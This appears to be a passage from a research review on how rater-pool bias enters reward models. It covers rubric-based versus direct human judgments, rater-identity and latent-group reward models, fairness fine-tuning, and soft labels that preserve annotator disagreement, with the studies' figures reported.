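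Item scores can also be less informative than a direct comparison. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs whose relative quality the researchers already knew. They preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, while human rubric scores ranked the outputs correctly only 54.2% of the time, not much better than chance. A developer who switched to a rubric in that case would lose much of the information about which response is better, and might not remove the raters' bias.

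### Why factual questions cannot replace judgments

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows that turning judgment-heavy items into factual ones can produce a different standard from the one people apply when they judge directly. For example, instead of asking whether a response sounds caring, a developer could ask whether it acknowledges the user's pain and offers further help, then count it as caring if it does both.

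The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code prohibited three features. The dog rules, for instance, might exclude a large dog, and the meal policy excluded meals high in sugar. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to label them.

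Twenty people marked whether each of the three features was present in each image or text, without seeing the rule. If they marked any feature, the researchers counted a violation. Another twenty people saw the rule, judged whether each image or text broke it, and then gave their reasons. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two methods gave significantly different results on 37.8% of the images, and on 63.3% of the images where people answering the factual questions disagreed substantially.

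Part of the difference could come from combining three answers. If people wrongly mark each of three absent features 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will report at least one 14% of the time. But people answering the factual questions also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often, which this arithmetic does not explain. The difference also remained when the researchers told them what the labels were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office.

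Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether something is a violation, perhaps because a wrong accusation could hurt somebody. A mistake about whether a dog is large seems less serious. If so, the factual answers omit a consideration that matters to the judgment.

Models trained on the factual answers also found too many violations, and they predicted people's direct judgments less accurately than models trained on those judgments. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore warn against a "just the facts" approach to removing human bias, since it can give a false impression of objectivity. They recommend collecting direct judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias.

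This warning applies less to items that code can settle. By design, the study included features with some subjectivity, such as a dog's size, whereas a paragraph count leaves no room for the benefit of the doubt. The study also compared two ways of asking rather than groups of raters, so it does not show whether factual questions narrow the gaps between groups.

In this study, factual questions led to a harsher standard, but how much harsher varied from one image or text to another, and the gap was often larger in contentious cases. Replacing a judgment with factual questions could therefore change which of two responses scores higher. A uniformly harsher standard might not matter much to a reward model, because an equal penalty on both responses leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

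### Enforcing one reading or recording many

After separating out the checkable items, a developer still has to decide how raters should judge the rest. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe two options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Raters can all apply one standard spelled out in the guidelines (prescriptive annotation), or they can give their own views, with the differences recorded (descriptive annotation).

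To illustrate the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made raters agree much more, but a short definition did not help. People who received only the definition disagreed about largely the same posts as people who gave their personal views, which suggests that they used their own standards. Raters would probably do the same with a rubric item that just says "sounds caring".

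The higher agreement doesn't show that there is less bias, because the labels now reflect the views of whoever wrote the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider neither option better in general. A company that has to enforce a content policy needs one standard, and written guidelines at least let outsiders see and challenge it. But guidelines cannot cover every case, so raters still use some of their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work.

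Recording many views avoids imposing one standard, but it takes far more ratings. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about a single entry requires dozens or even hundreds of people. With 50 raters for each of the seven judgment-heavy items in the character rubric, every response would need 350 judgments. If a developer collects only three ratings per item and keeps the majority label, that label neither reflects a clear standard nor gives a good estimate of public opinion.

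### Clearer items and shared headings

Rewriting a rubric item more clearly might reduce disagreement about it among raters or judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five LLM judges and three datasets that already had human ratings. A language model split each rubric into sub-criteria, unless it was already divided, and then rewrote the ones on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of other sub-criteria.

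On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the rewriting increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and rewriting the other sub-criteria had little effect. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. Kendall's tau was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the rewritten one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other two datasets, HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

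Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement among judges can show where an item is ambiguous but not which reading the human raters intended. For example, "caring" might mean sympathetic or practical. If the rewritten item specifies sympathy, all five judges may agree, even though the raters meant practical help. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels, or the raters' original instructions, to choose between readings.

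They also tested splitting on its own by giving the judges the list of sub-criteria without rewriting any of them. Alpha fell slightly on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.556, and on HealthBench, from 0.375 to 0.358, although the second drop could be due to chance. So giving judges a list of smaller items doesn't automatically make them more consistent.

The procedure was also supposed to move checkable sub-criteria to code, but it moved none of the 75. Some may still have been checkable, because the researchers provided only four programs, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting debris and word overlap with the source. None of these could compare doses with a reference source, for instance. Han and Kim acknowledge that their results don't show whether moving items to code helps.

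Sharing a list of rubric headings can increase agreement between judges even when each judge defines the headings for itself. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three LLM judges score writing by two language models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between the judges' scores was 0.22 for one model's writing and 0.25 for the other's. When the judges shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but each wrote its own criteria under them, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Sharing a complete rubric had no consistent further effect.

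Song and colleagues attribute about 62% of the judges' agreement to shared structure and call much of that agreement an illusion. That goes too far, because judges who answer different questions have no reason to give the same scores. Agreement may have risen partly because the shared headings had judges assess the same qualities. But the headings also determined which qualities counted, and judges can't disagree about warmth if no heading covers it. Without human ratings, the study cannot show whether the shared headings brought the scores closer to people's views.

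### The judgment that remains

Even if code can check every item in a rubric, someone has to decide which items to include. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a language model wrote an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China. With a standard rubric, judges scored it above 9 out of 10, although a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. When the judges first had to recall relevant background knowledge and write their own rubrics, one still gave it 9.9, but the other two gave it 6.5 and 3.7. The ban was a checkable fact, but the standard rubric had not led the judges to check it.

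Generating rubric items from preference data can turn raters' tastes into written rules. For OpenRubrics, a language model was given the winning and losing responses and wrote criteria to explain the result. Liu and colleagues then kept a rubric only if a model using it picked the same winner. If a pool dominated by group A prefers brief answers, a rubric that rewards brevity will tend to pass this test and one that rewards warmth will tend to fail. The character rubric's item about unnecessary elaboration builds in a preference about length, which is the most common subject of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

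Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive criteria. For the science and medical prompts, the preferences came from existing reward models, so the rubrics could also reproduce those models' biases. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 across a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best similar-sized alternative. But a rubric can improve accuracy in predicting the preferred response and still reproduce a bias in the preferences.

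Having a model write the rubric items does not avoid the problem of choosing them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that model-written rubrics performed considerably worse than expert-written ones on 1,147 difficult comparisons. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), experts approved 84% of the rubrics a model extracted from machine-learning papers, but approving a finished list is easier than noticing what it leaves out.

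Adding up rubric items can also introduce a bias toward length. When Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans that satisfied such rubrics, the plans became much longer, and they had to impose a strict length limit. A longer plan has more chances to satisfy each item, and LLM judges tend to favor length. Without a limit, a rubric that never mentions length could still favor the preferences of people who like detailed answers.

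Code can check whether a response exceeds a word limit, but somebody has to set the limit first, and that choice is a judgment. If group A wants at most 60 words and group B is happy with 150, a limit of 60 applies group A's preference to every response.

In the balanced pool of the worked example, the one-paragraph response wins only if the paragraph limit has a weight of more than half a point, and nothing in the two responses determines whether it should have that much weight.

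Even experts may set weights that do not match their priorities. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. They had a panel mark each item as essential or not and compared the votes with the item's weight. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they could calculate it, meaning that less essential items in those rubrics tended to carry more weight.

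However, the panel was five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5. The mismatch could reflect the model's mistakes as well as the experts', and a correlation over a short list of items can be negative by chance. A simpler calculation, which depends less on the exact ranking, shows that on average a response could fail the lowest-weighted item the panel considered essential and still keep 95% of the points. Under such a rubric, a response could lose fewer points for a wrong dose than for missing a few style items.

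Developers could instead fit the weights to raters' overall choices, but the score would then depend again on who is in the pool. If group A cares mostly about accuracy and group B cares equally about accuracy and warmth, a pool drawn mostly from group A will produce a low weight for warmth. This would happen even if both groups agreed on which responses were accurate and which were warm.

### Comparing split and unsplit ratings

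The closest existing test comes from the InfoBench data that Huynh and colleagues analyzed. The same three experts scored each of 250 responses from 1 to 5 overall and answered the yes-or-no questions about its instructions. Kendall's tau between the overall scores and the share of "yes" answers was only about 0.54. Ignoring ties, the two methods put about 77% of response pairs in the same order.

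Splitting can therefore change the result considerably even with the same raters. One likely reason is that the share of "yes" answers gives every instruction equal weight, while the experts may have cared more about some than others. But the data do not show which method is less biased, because the analysis did not compare groups of raters or train reward models.

A direct test would recruit people from two groups known to differ, such as liberals and conservatives, who rated emotional awareness differently in Ali and colleagues' study. Everyone would judge the same pairs of responses twice, a few weeks apart, once by choosing the better response and once by marking rubric items. Half the participants would start with each method. In some pairs, one response would contain a factual error, which would be checked against a reference source in the rubric version. In others, both responses would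 be accurate and differ only in tone.

The researchers would then train four reward models from the same starting model, one for each combination of group and method, using equal numbers of ratings. They would compare the models' predicted chances that one response beats the other. Models trained on random halves of a single group would serve as a baseline.

Suppose that, when trained on overall choices, the two groups' models differed by 10 percentage points on the pairs with an error and by 30 on the pairs that differed only in tone. If splitting the rubric reduces bias only in factual judgments, the first gap should fall towards zero and the second should stay near 30. If the second gap also shrank, splitting might have helped raters apply a common standard, or the rubric might have left out what the groups disagreed about. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could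 ask a representative sample of the target population for overall preferences and see which models matched them more closely.

Researchers could also score the split ratings twice, once with the same weights for both groups and once with weights fitted to each group's overall choices. If the groups' models differed only with fitted weights, the two groups would see the same qualities in the responses but value them differently, and rewording the items would not remove that difference.

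## Does modelling each rater's identity reduce the bias?

Modelling raters separately can reduce bias, but only if the developer also decides whose predicted ratings should count. A model given each rater's identity usually predicts ratings more accurately than one that treats all raters alike. Demographic labels help much less, and hardly at all for raters who were not in the training data. Most studies of rater models measure only predictive accuracy, which can improve while the reward used in training stays just as biased.

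### How the rater enters the reward

An ordinary reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, whoever is judging. A rater model adds an input $u$ that describes the rater, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid x,u) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,u) - r(x,B,u)\big).$$

| Design | What the model learns | What $u$ must be when the model is used |
|---|---|---|
| Rater vector | A list of numbers for each rater, fitted to that person's choices | A known rater's identifier, or a generic vector for anyone else |
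| Demographic input | How ratings vary with age, gender and so on | A demographic profile |
| Latent groups | Several reward functions, with groups inferred from the choices | A group, a mix of groups, or a context that indicates the mix |

In the simplest version of the first design, the score is $r(x,y,u) = e_u \cdot h(x,y)$. Here $h(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and $e_u$ holds the weights that rater $u$ gives them. The second design replaces the identifier with a profile $d_u$, giving $r(x,y,d_u)$. The third treats each choice as coming from one of $K$ hidden groups:

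$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big),$$

where $w_k(x)$ is the weight of group $k$ for that prompt.

In the earlier paracetamol example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the brief answer to the chatty one. If group A supplies 80% of the ratings, an ordinary reward model scores the brief answer 0.85 higher for everyone. A model that is given each rater's group scores it 1.39 higher for group A and 0.85 lower for group B. With enough ratings from each group, these two differences don't depend on how much of the pool each group makes up.

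The makeup of the rater pool matters again when the model has to score an answer for an unknown person. If the developer uses a generic vector fitted to all the ratings, the gap returns to 0.85. If the developer instead weights the two groups' predicted choices by their equal shares of the population, the gap is 0.20, as with a balanced pool. The weights remove the skew, and the rater model only lets the developer apply them after training. Hidden groups are harder to reweight because no census records their sizes.

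### From simulated juries to personalized rewards

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, which predicts the toxicity of online comments. Its dataset has 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from about 17,000 raters. The model combines the text with one vector for the rater and others for the rater's demographic groups. A developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with new draws and takes the median of the averages as the final verdict.

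On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. Part of that improvement may come simply from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which just raising or lowering each rater's predicted scores by a fixed amount made predictions far more accurate.

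*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* gives demographics a larger role. Its model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. A gate uses the text, the rater's vector and the demographic vectors to choose two or three experts for each case. On the same toxicity data, DEM-MoE had a lower average error than every competing model in every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and on doctor–patient communication. On chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little, it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model.

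Jury Learning did much worse than DEM-MoE on the toxicity data, even though it was developed on those comments. This may be because only 40% of raters in that dataset overlapped between training and test, compared with 85–92% in the other four datasets. The main comparison pools familiar and new raters, so it cannot show how much the demographic inputs help with new ones.

Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) later applied rater vectors to reward models in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. They gave each rater the vector $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $e_0$ is shared by all raters and $o_u$ is personal. Training minimizes a mix of two losses, one computed with $e_u$ and the other with $e_0$. They trained on 23,292 comparisons of summaries by the ten most prolific raters in an OpenAI dataset.

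| Reward model | Accuracy on the ten raters | Accuracy on other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| Personal vectors, both losses | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| Personal vectors, personal loss only | 58.59% | 57.10% |

The best version gained the same 1.45 percentage points on the ten raters as on people for whom it had only the generic vector. If the gain came from modelling the raters' individual tastes, it should have been larger for the ten. It is therefore more likely a side effect of the extra vectors or the combined loss.

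A rater model can also improve without changing which response it prefers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM and adjusts its scores to each participant's use of the 100-point scale:

$$\text{predicted rating} = a_u\, r(x,y) + b_u.$$

The typical error fell by 8.58%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points. Adjusting only $b_u$, the participant's baseline, reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from learning who gives high scores and who gives low ones. Accuracy in picking the preferred response stayed at 68.34%, because the response with the higher reward still gets the higher predicted rating as long as $a_u$ is positive. For the same reason, any skew in the underlying order of responses remains.

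Predicting which answer suits a particular person is still difficult. On a version of PRISM adapted for personalization, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tuned reward model is correct about 63% of the time, whether it has 8 or 70 billion parameters. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), people checked both answers in each of 2,830 pairs for correctness and relevance, so that general quality would not reveal the preferred one. Raj reports a best score of 75.9% on this benchmark. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalized answers correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Those ratings came from trained annotators who agreed only moderately with one another, and the researchers argue that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

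### Groups inferred from choices

Developers can use latent groups to look for differences in preferences without knowing anything about the raters. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if groups have different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry score leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The method first trains several reward functions on ordinary comparisons. A small network called a router then learns how to weight them from about 50 examples per criterion, each with a context such as an instruction to favor clarity. When the trained model is used, $u$ is this context rather than a person.

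Average accuracy rose from 76.3% with a single reward to 78.3% with MiCRo on HelpSteer2, and from 65.9% to 82.2% on RPR, a dataset that states a criterion for each comparison. The gain on RPR depended heavily on the training data. When Shen and colleagues trained both methods on a much larger general dataset instead, accuracy on RPR was 80.0% with a single reward and 81.1% with MiCRo.

The "groups" in these tests were criteria such as correctness, verbosity and humor, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues built the training pairs by ranking the same responses separately on each criterion and mixing the results. The tests therefore show that the method can partly recover different standards from mixed choices, but not that it can find communities of raters. Some of the contexts were also synthetic.

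### Demographic labels compared with identifiers

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a model can learn a person's judgments from a demographic profile. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States:

| Task | Texts | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 |
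| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 350 | 104 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 |

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with an output layer like a reward model's, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identifier such as "72", or both. They trained each version 30 times on each task because small differences can be due to chance.

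In the first test, the texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data. Demographics improved predictions on all five tasks, but identifiers improved them far more, and adding demographics to the identifiers made no substantial difference. In the second test, the raters were new, and demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Identifiers did not help either, as expected, because the new raters' identifiers were not in the training data.

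Demographics told the model little about new raters, but they helped with familiar ones, seemingly because the model used rare profiles to identify individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters whose combination was common. In the politeness data, for example, 24 people were White women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was a Hispanic or Latino man aged 18 to 24 with a graduate degree. The gains were largest for raters with unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for those with common ones.

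Orlikowski and colleagues also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The test on new raters cannot rule this out, because a rare profile in the test set will often have no match in the training data. The study covers only four traits. The researchers also note that earlier work by Fleisig and others found demographics more useful than identifiers.

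Even so, the results are evidence against using a group label as a stand-in for a person's views. They fit Saakyan and colleagues' finding that demographics explain only about 5% of the variation in strictness between raters. In PRISM, Raj found that only one of six traits, gender, was clearly linked to participants' baselines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

A rater's group can affect a reward model even when it doesn't help predict that rater's choice. Suppose 60% of group A and 55% of group B prefer the brief answer. The best guess for every rater is "brief", so knowing the group would not change any guess. But the fitted reward gap would be 0.41 for group A and 0.20 for group B, so the weight given to each group in the pool would still affect the reward model.

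### Measuring and repairing gaps between groups

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audits nine reward models with PRISM by comparing their choices with those of people from each group. A group's agreement with a reward model is the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the participant. The gap for a trait is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement among its groups.

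| Trait | Smallest gap in any of the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The gap for religion looks large partly because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of many groups, some of them small. One model's gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and anyone who scores responses at random will agree with any reward model about half the time. A group with harder prompts or less consistent ratings would therefore show low agreement even if the reward model had no bias against its views.

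In a second test, language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each group. A reward model gave the non-religious answers an average score of −6.33 and the Buddhist answers −7.23. These scores show how the reward model rates a language model's impression of Buddhists, which may be a stereotype.

The proposed repair, called FaRM, fine-tunes the reward model to give such paired answers equal scores. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ written for two different groups, it minimizes

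$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{average of }\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $\theta_0$ are their original values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training resists change. The table gives the gap averaged across all nine traits, followed by scores on four standard tests of reward models.

| Measure | Gemma 2B, before → after | Llama 3B, before → after |
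|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 5.9 → 3.4 points | 5.5 → 3.1 points |
| Chat | 94.4 → 88.8 | 91.6 → 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8 → 37.8 | 84.9 → 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 → 45.4 | 92.7 → 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 → 71.1 | 94.5 → 86.1 |

The average gap shrank by more than 40%, but every test score fell. Li and colleagues call the loss slight, yet the Llama model's average error rate on the four tests nearly doubled, from 9% to 18%. Some of the narrowing may come from this loss of accuracy, since a model that ranked responses at random would agree equally badly with every group. However, Li and colleagues also report that agreement rose for some groups that had been poorly served, which random errors would not explain.

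FaRM doesn't use a rater's identity. It also treats every difference in score between two groups' answers as unfair, even if one answer contains a factual error.

### Training for the worst-off group

With a separate reward for each group, a developer can train the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices and then retraining the reward models. The language model $\pi$ is then trained to maximize

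$$\min_u \big(\text{average reward for group } u\big) - \beta \times \text{drift from the starting model}.$$

GPT-4 simulated the raters in three experiments with two groups each. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, models trained on a single reward beat the starting model 54–56% of the time by the majority's standard and 45–46% by the minority's. Worst-group training raised the minority's figure to 56–60%. The majority's win rate was at most about one point below the best that any single-reward model achieved, but the comparison used only 50 prompts, too few to measure a difference that small.

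The downside could be much greater when no answer suits both groups. A Bradley–Terry model also determines only the differences between scores, not where each group's scale starts, so it cannot determine which group is worse off. Suppose the chatty answer scores 0 for both groups, and the brief one scores 1.39 for group A and −0.85 for group B. Ignoring the drift penalty, worst-group training would always choose the chatty answer. If we instead set the brief answer to 0 for both groups and keep the same differences, it would always choose the brief one. The developer therefore needs some other way to compare the two groups' satisfaction.

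### Stereotypes, privacy and sparse data

A demographic rater model risks treating everyone in a group as alike. Gordon and colleagues address this by predicting each rater's judgments individually and showing where each rater falls within the group's range. The jury is still only as varied as the dataset, however. If the dataset contains three Indigenous raters, every Indigenous juror will be based on those three people.

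Models of individual raters also raise a privacy problem, because they can predict what a real person would say about texts that person never saw. Removing names and identifiers may not be enough, since Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that a rare profile can identify someone. Broader categories would protect raters better but make the profiles much less useful. MiCRo avoids the problem by relying on what the user wants in an answer instead of who the user is.

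Many raters also supply too few ratings for a model of their own. Raj's solution is to mix an estimate from the rater's own data with the average for all raters, giving the rater's own estimate the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much raters really differ and $V$ is the uncertainty in the estimate for this rater. Suppose raters' baselines have a variance of 100, and single ratings vary around a rater's own baseline with a variance of 400. After four ratings, $V$ is 100 and the weight is 0.5, so a rater who scores 20 points below average is treated as 10 below. After 16 ratings, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 16 below.

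In PRISM, this method began to beat a single adjustment for everyone at five ratings per person, while fully separate estimates for each person needed 20. The method still made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which mostly reflects the majority. If members of a minority tend to supply fewer ratings, the method will preserve their differences least.

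### Whose view should apply?

When a general-purpose chatbot answers a stranger, the developer using a rater model must choose the rater identity $u$. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people in the original dataset. These choices changed 14% of the verdicts.

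Gordon and colleagues argue that ordinary training also involves such a choice, because the largest group's views prevail, and that with an explicit jury people can at least see the choice and challenge it. Their system can also change the jury with the topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's issues. But someone has to decide which jurors each topic needs, and moderators of one community have a clearer mandate to do that than a company whose chatbot serves many countries.

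A developer could avoid choosing a jury by personalizing the chatbot to each user's own preferences. That works for tone, but users may also prefer answers that agree with their mistakes. Li, Lipton and Leqi intend the shared vector $e_0$ to capture common standards such as factuality and safety, but their training method doesn't prevent a personal vector from rewarding answers that agree with a false belief. The developer would still have to score facts such as the dose separately, as in a split rubric.

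## Does keeping disagreement in the training labels reduce the bias?

Keeping disagreement in the training labels removes the skew that majority voting adds, but it leaves the skew that comes from who did the rating. Correcting that requires reweighting, which works only if the developer knows each rater's group and each group's share of the target population. Keeping every vote also doesn't teach an ordinary reward model which responses divide people, although models that predict a spread of scores do somewhat better. The main experiments measured accuracy, toxicity or the match between predictions and votes, and none compared how well the resulting models served different groups.

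### Five ways to record five votes

Suppose five raters compare the brief and chatty answers to the paracetamol question, both of which give the right dose. On NVIDIA's scale, where negative numbers favor the brief answer, the raters give scores of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3.

| Method | Training label | Reward gap that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Brief is better | As large as possible |
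| Average | Brief is better by 0.2 points | 0.2 points on the raters' scale |
| All individual votes | Three votes for brief, two for chatty | 0.41 |
| Soft label | Brief wins with probability 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Distributional reward model | The whole range of votes | 0.2 points, with a spread of 1.9 |

With a majority label, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one, so the loss sets no limit on the gap between their scores. In practice, similar pairs with the opposite label limit the gap.

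Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, so the two votes for the chatty answer, one of them emphatic, nearly cancel the three votes for the brief one. But the average doesn't show how strongly they disagree, since votes of −1, −1, −1, +1 and +1 have the same average even though nobody feels strongly.

Individual votes and soft labels lead to the same gap because the average loss over the five votes equals the loss for a soft label of 0.6. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote at random in each round of training also gives the same objective on average. The results can still differ. On a set of labeled photographs, the two methods did equally well when training used everybody's labels, but individual votes did better when training used only a few labels per photograph.

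*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that, when raters systematically disagree, the full set of votes estimates human judgment far better than any single vote. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), the right way to combine votes depends on what the developer assumes about the raters. Majority voting makes sense if they are all trying to report one true answer and sometimes get it wrong, while soft labels can preserve valid disagreement.

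### Recognizing divided pairs

Training on every rater's label should make a reward model score two responses more closely when raters disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training reward models built on Llama 3 8B, some on aggregated labels and others on every rater's label. It then measured the gap between the two responses' scores on 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

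A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores put the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner. When some raters clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, about 85% as large. The researchers report that models trained on every label also produced similar gaps for divided and agreed pairs.

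Training on every label shrank the score gaps between responses, even where raters agreed on a winner. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for the higher-scored response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where raters agreed on a winner and from 0.66 to 0.58 where they agreed on a tie.

A single gap also cannot distinguish indifference from conflict. If everyone finds two answers equally good, the best gap is zero, and it is also zero if half the raters strongly prefer each answer. The mean-and-variance model in *Diverging Preferences* therefore gives each response an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The difference between two responses follows a normal curve:

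$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ allows for raters judging similar responses alike, and during training it depends on how many raters called the pair a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares of votes match the actual ones as closely as possible. If A's average is 0.2 higher than B's, the spread of the difference determines what the model predicts:

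| Spread | Clearly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Clearly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 1% | 27% | 64% | 8% | under 1% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 18% | 20% | 17% | 20% |

The next table compares the models on accuracy and on detecting disagreement among raters. The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random pair with clear disagreement as more divisive than a random pair without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For the Bradley–Terry models, a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards counted as a sign of disagreement.

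| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of raters giving each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models and better at detecting when raters were divided, but its detection score of 0.615 means it still gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten. The Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than guessing at detecting division, perhaps because pairs that raters agree are tied also have small reward gaps. An earlier mean-and-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, was only 53.3% accurate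 on MultiPref.

Imperfect detection can still be useful. The researchers used the model in the table's last row to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by LLM judges. On 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to answer or refuse, and the LLM judge always preferred the response that answered. A developer could send such prompts to more raters or settle them with a written policy. But detecting disagreement doesn't show which group holds which view, so it cannot correct a skewed pool of raters.

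A normal curve also has only one peak, so it fits poorly when raters split into two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can predict several peaks, and it did so more often on HelpSteer2 examples where raters disagreed more. Soft labels alone may do little to help a model identify where people disagree. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, classifiers trained on soft labels were only 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC better at detecting contested comments than a simple word-frequency model.

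### Estimating disagreement from limited votes

Plain choices between A and B cannot determine the size of the spread in scores. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Diverging Preferences* avoids this problem by using graded votes and fixing in advance how large a difference counts as slight or clear.

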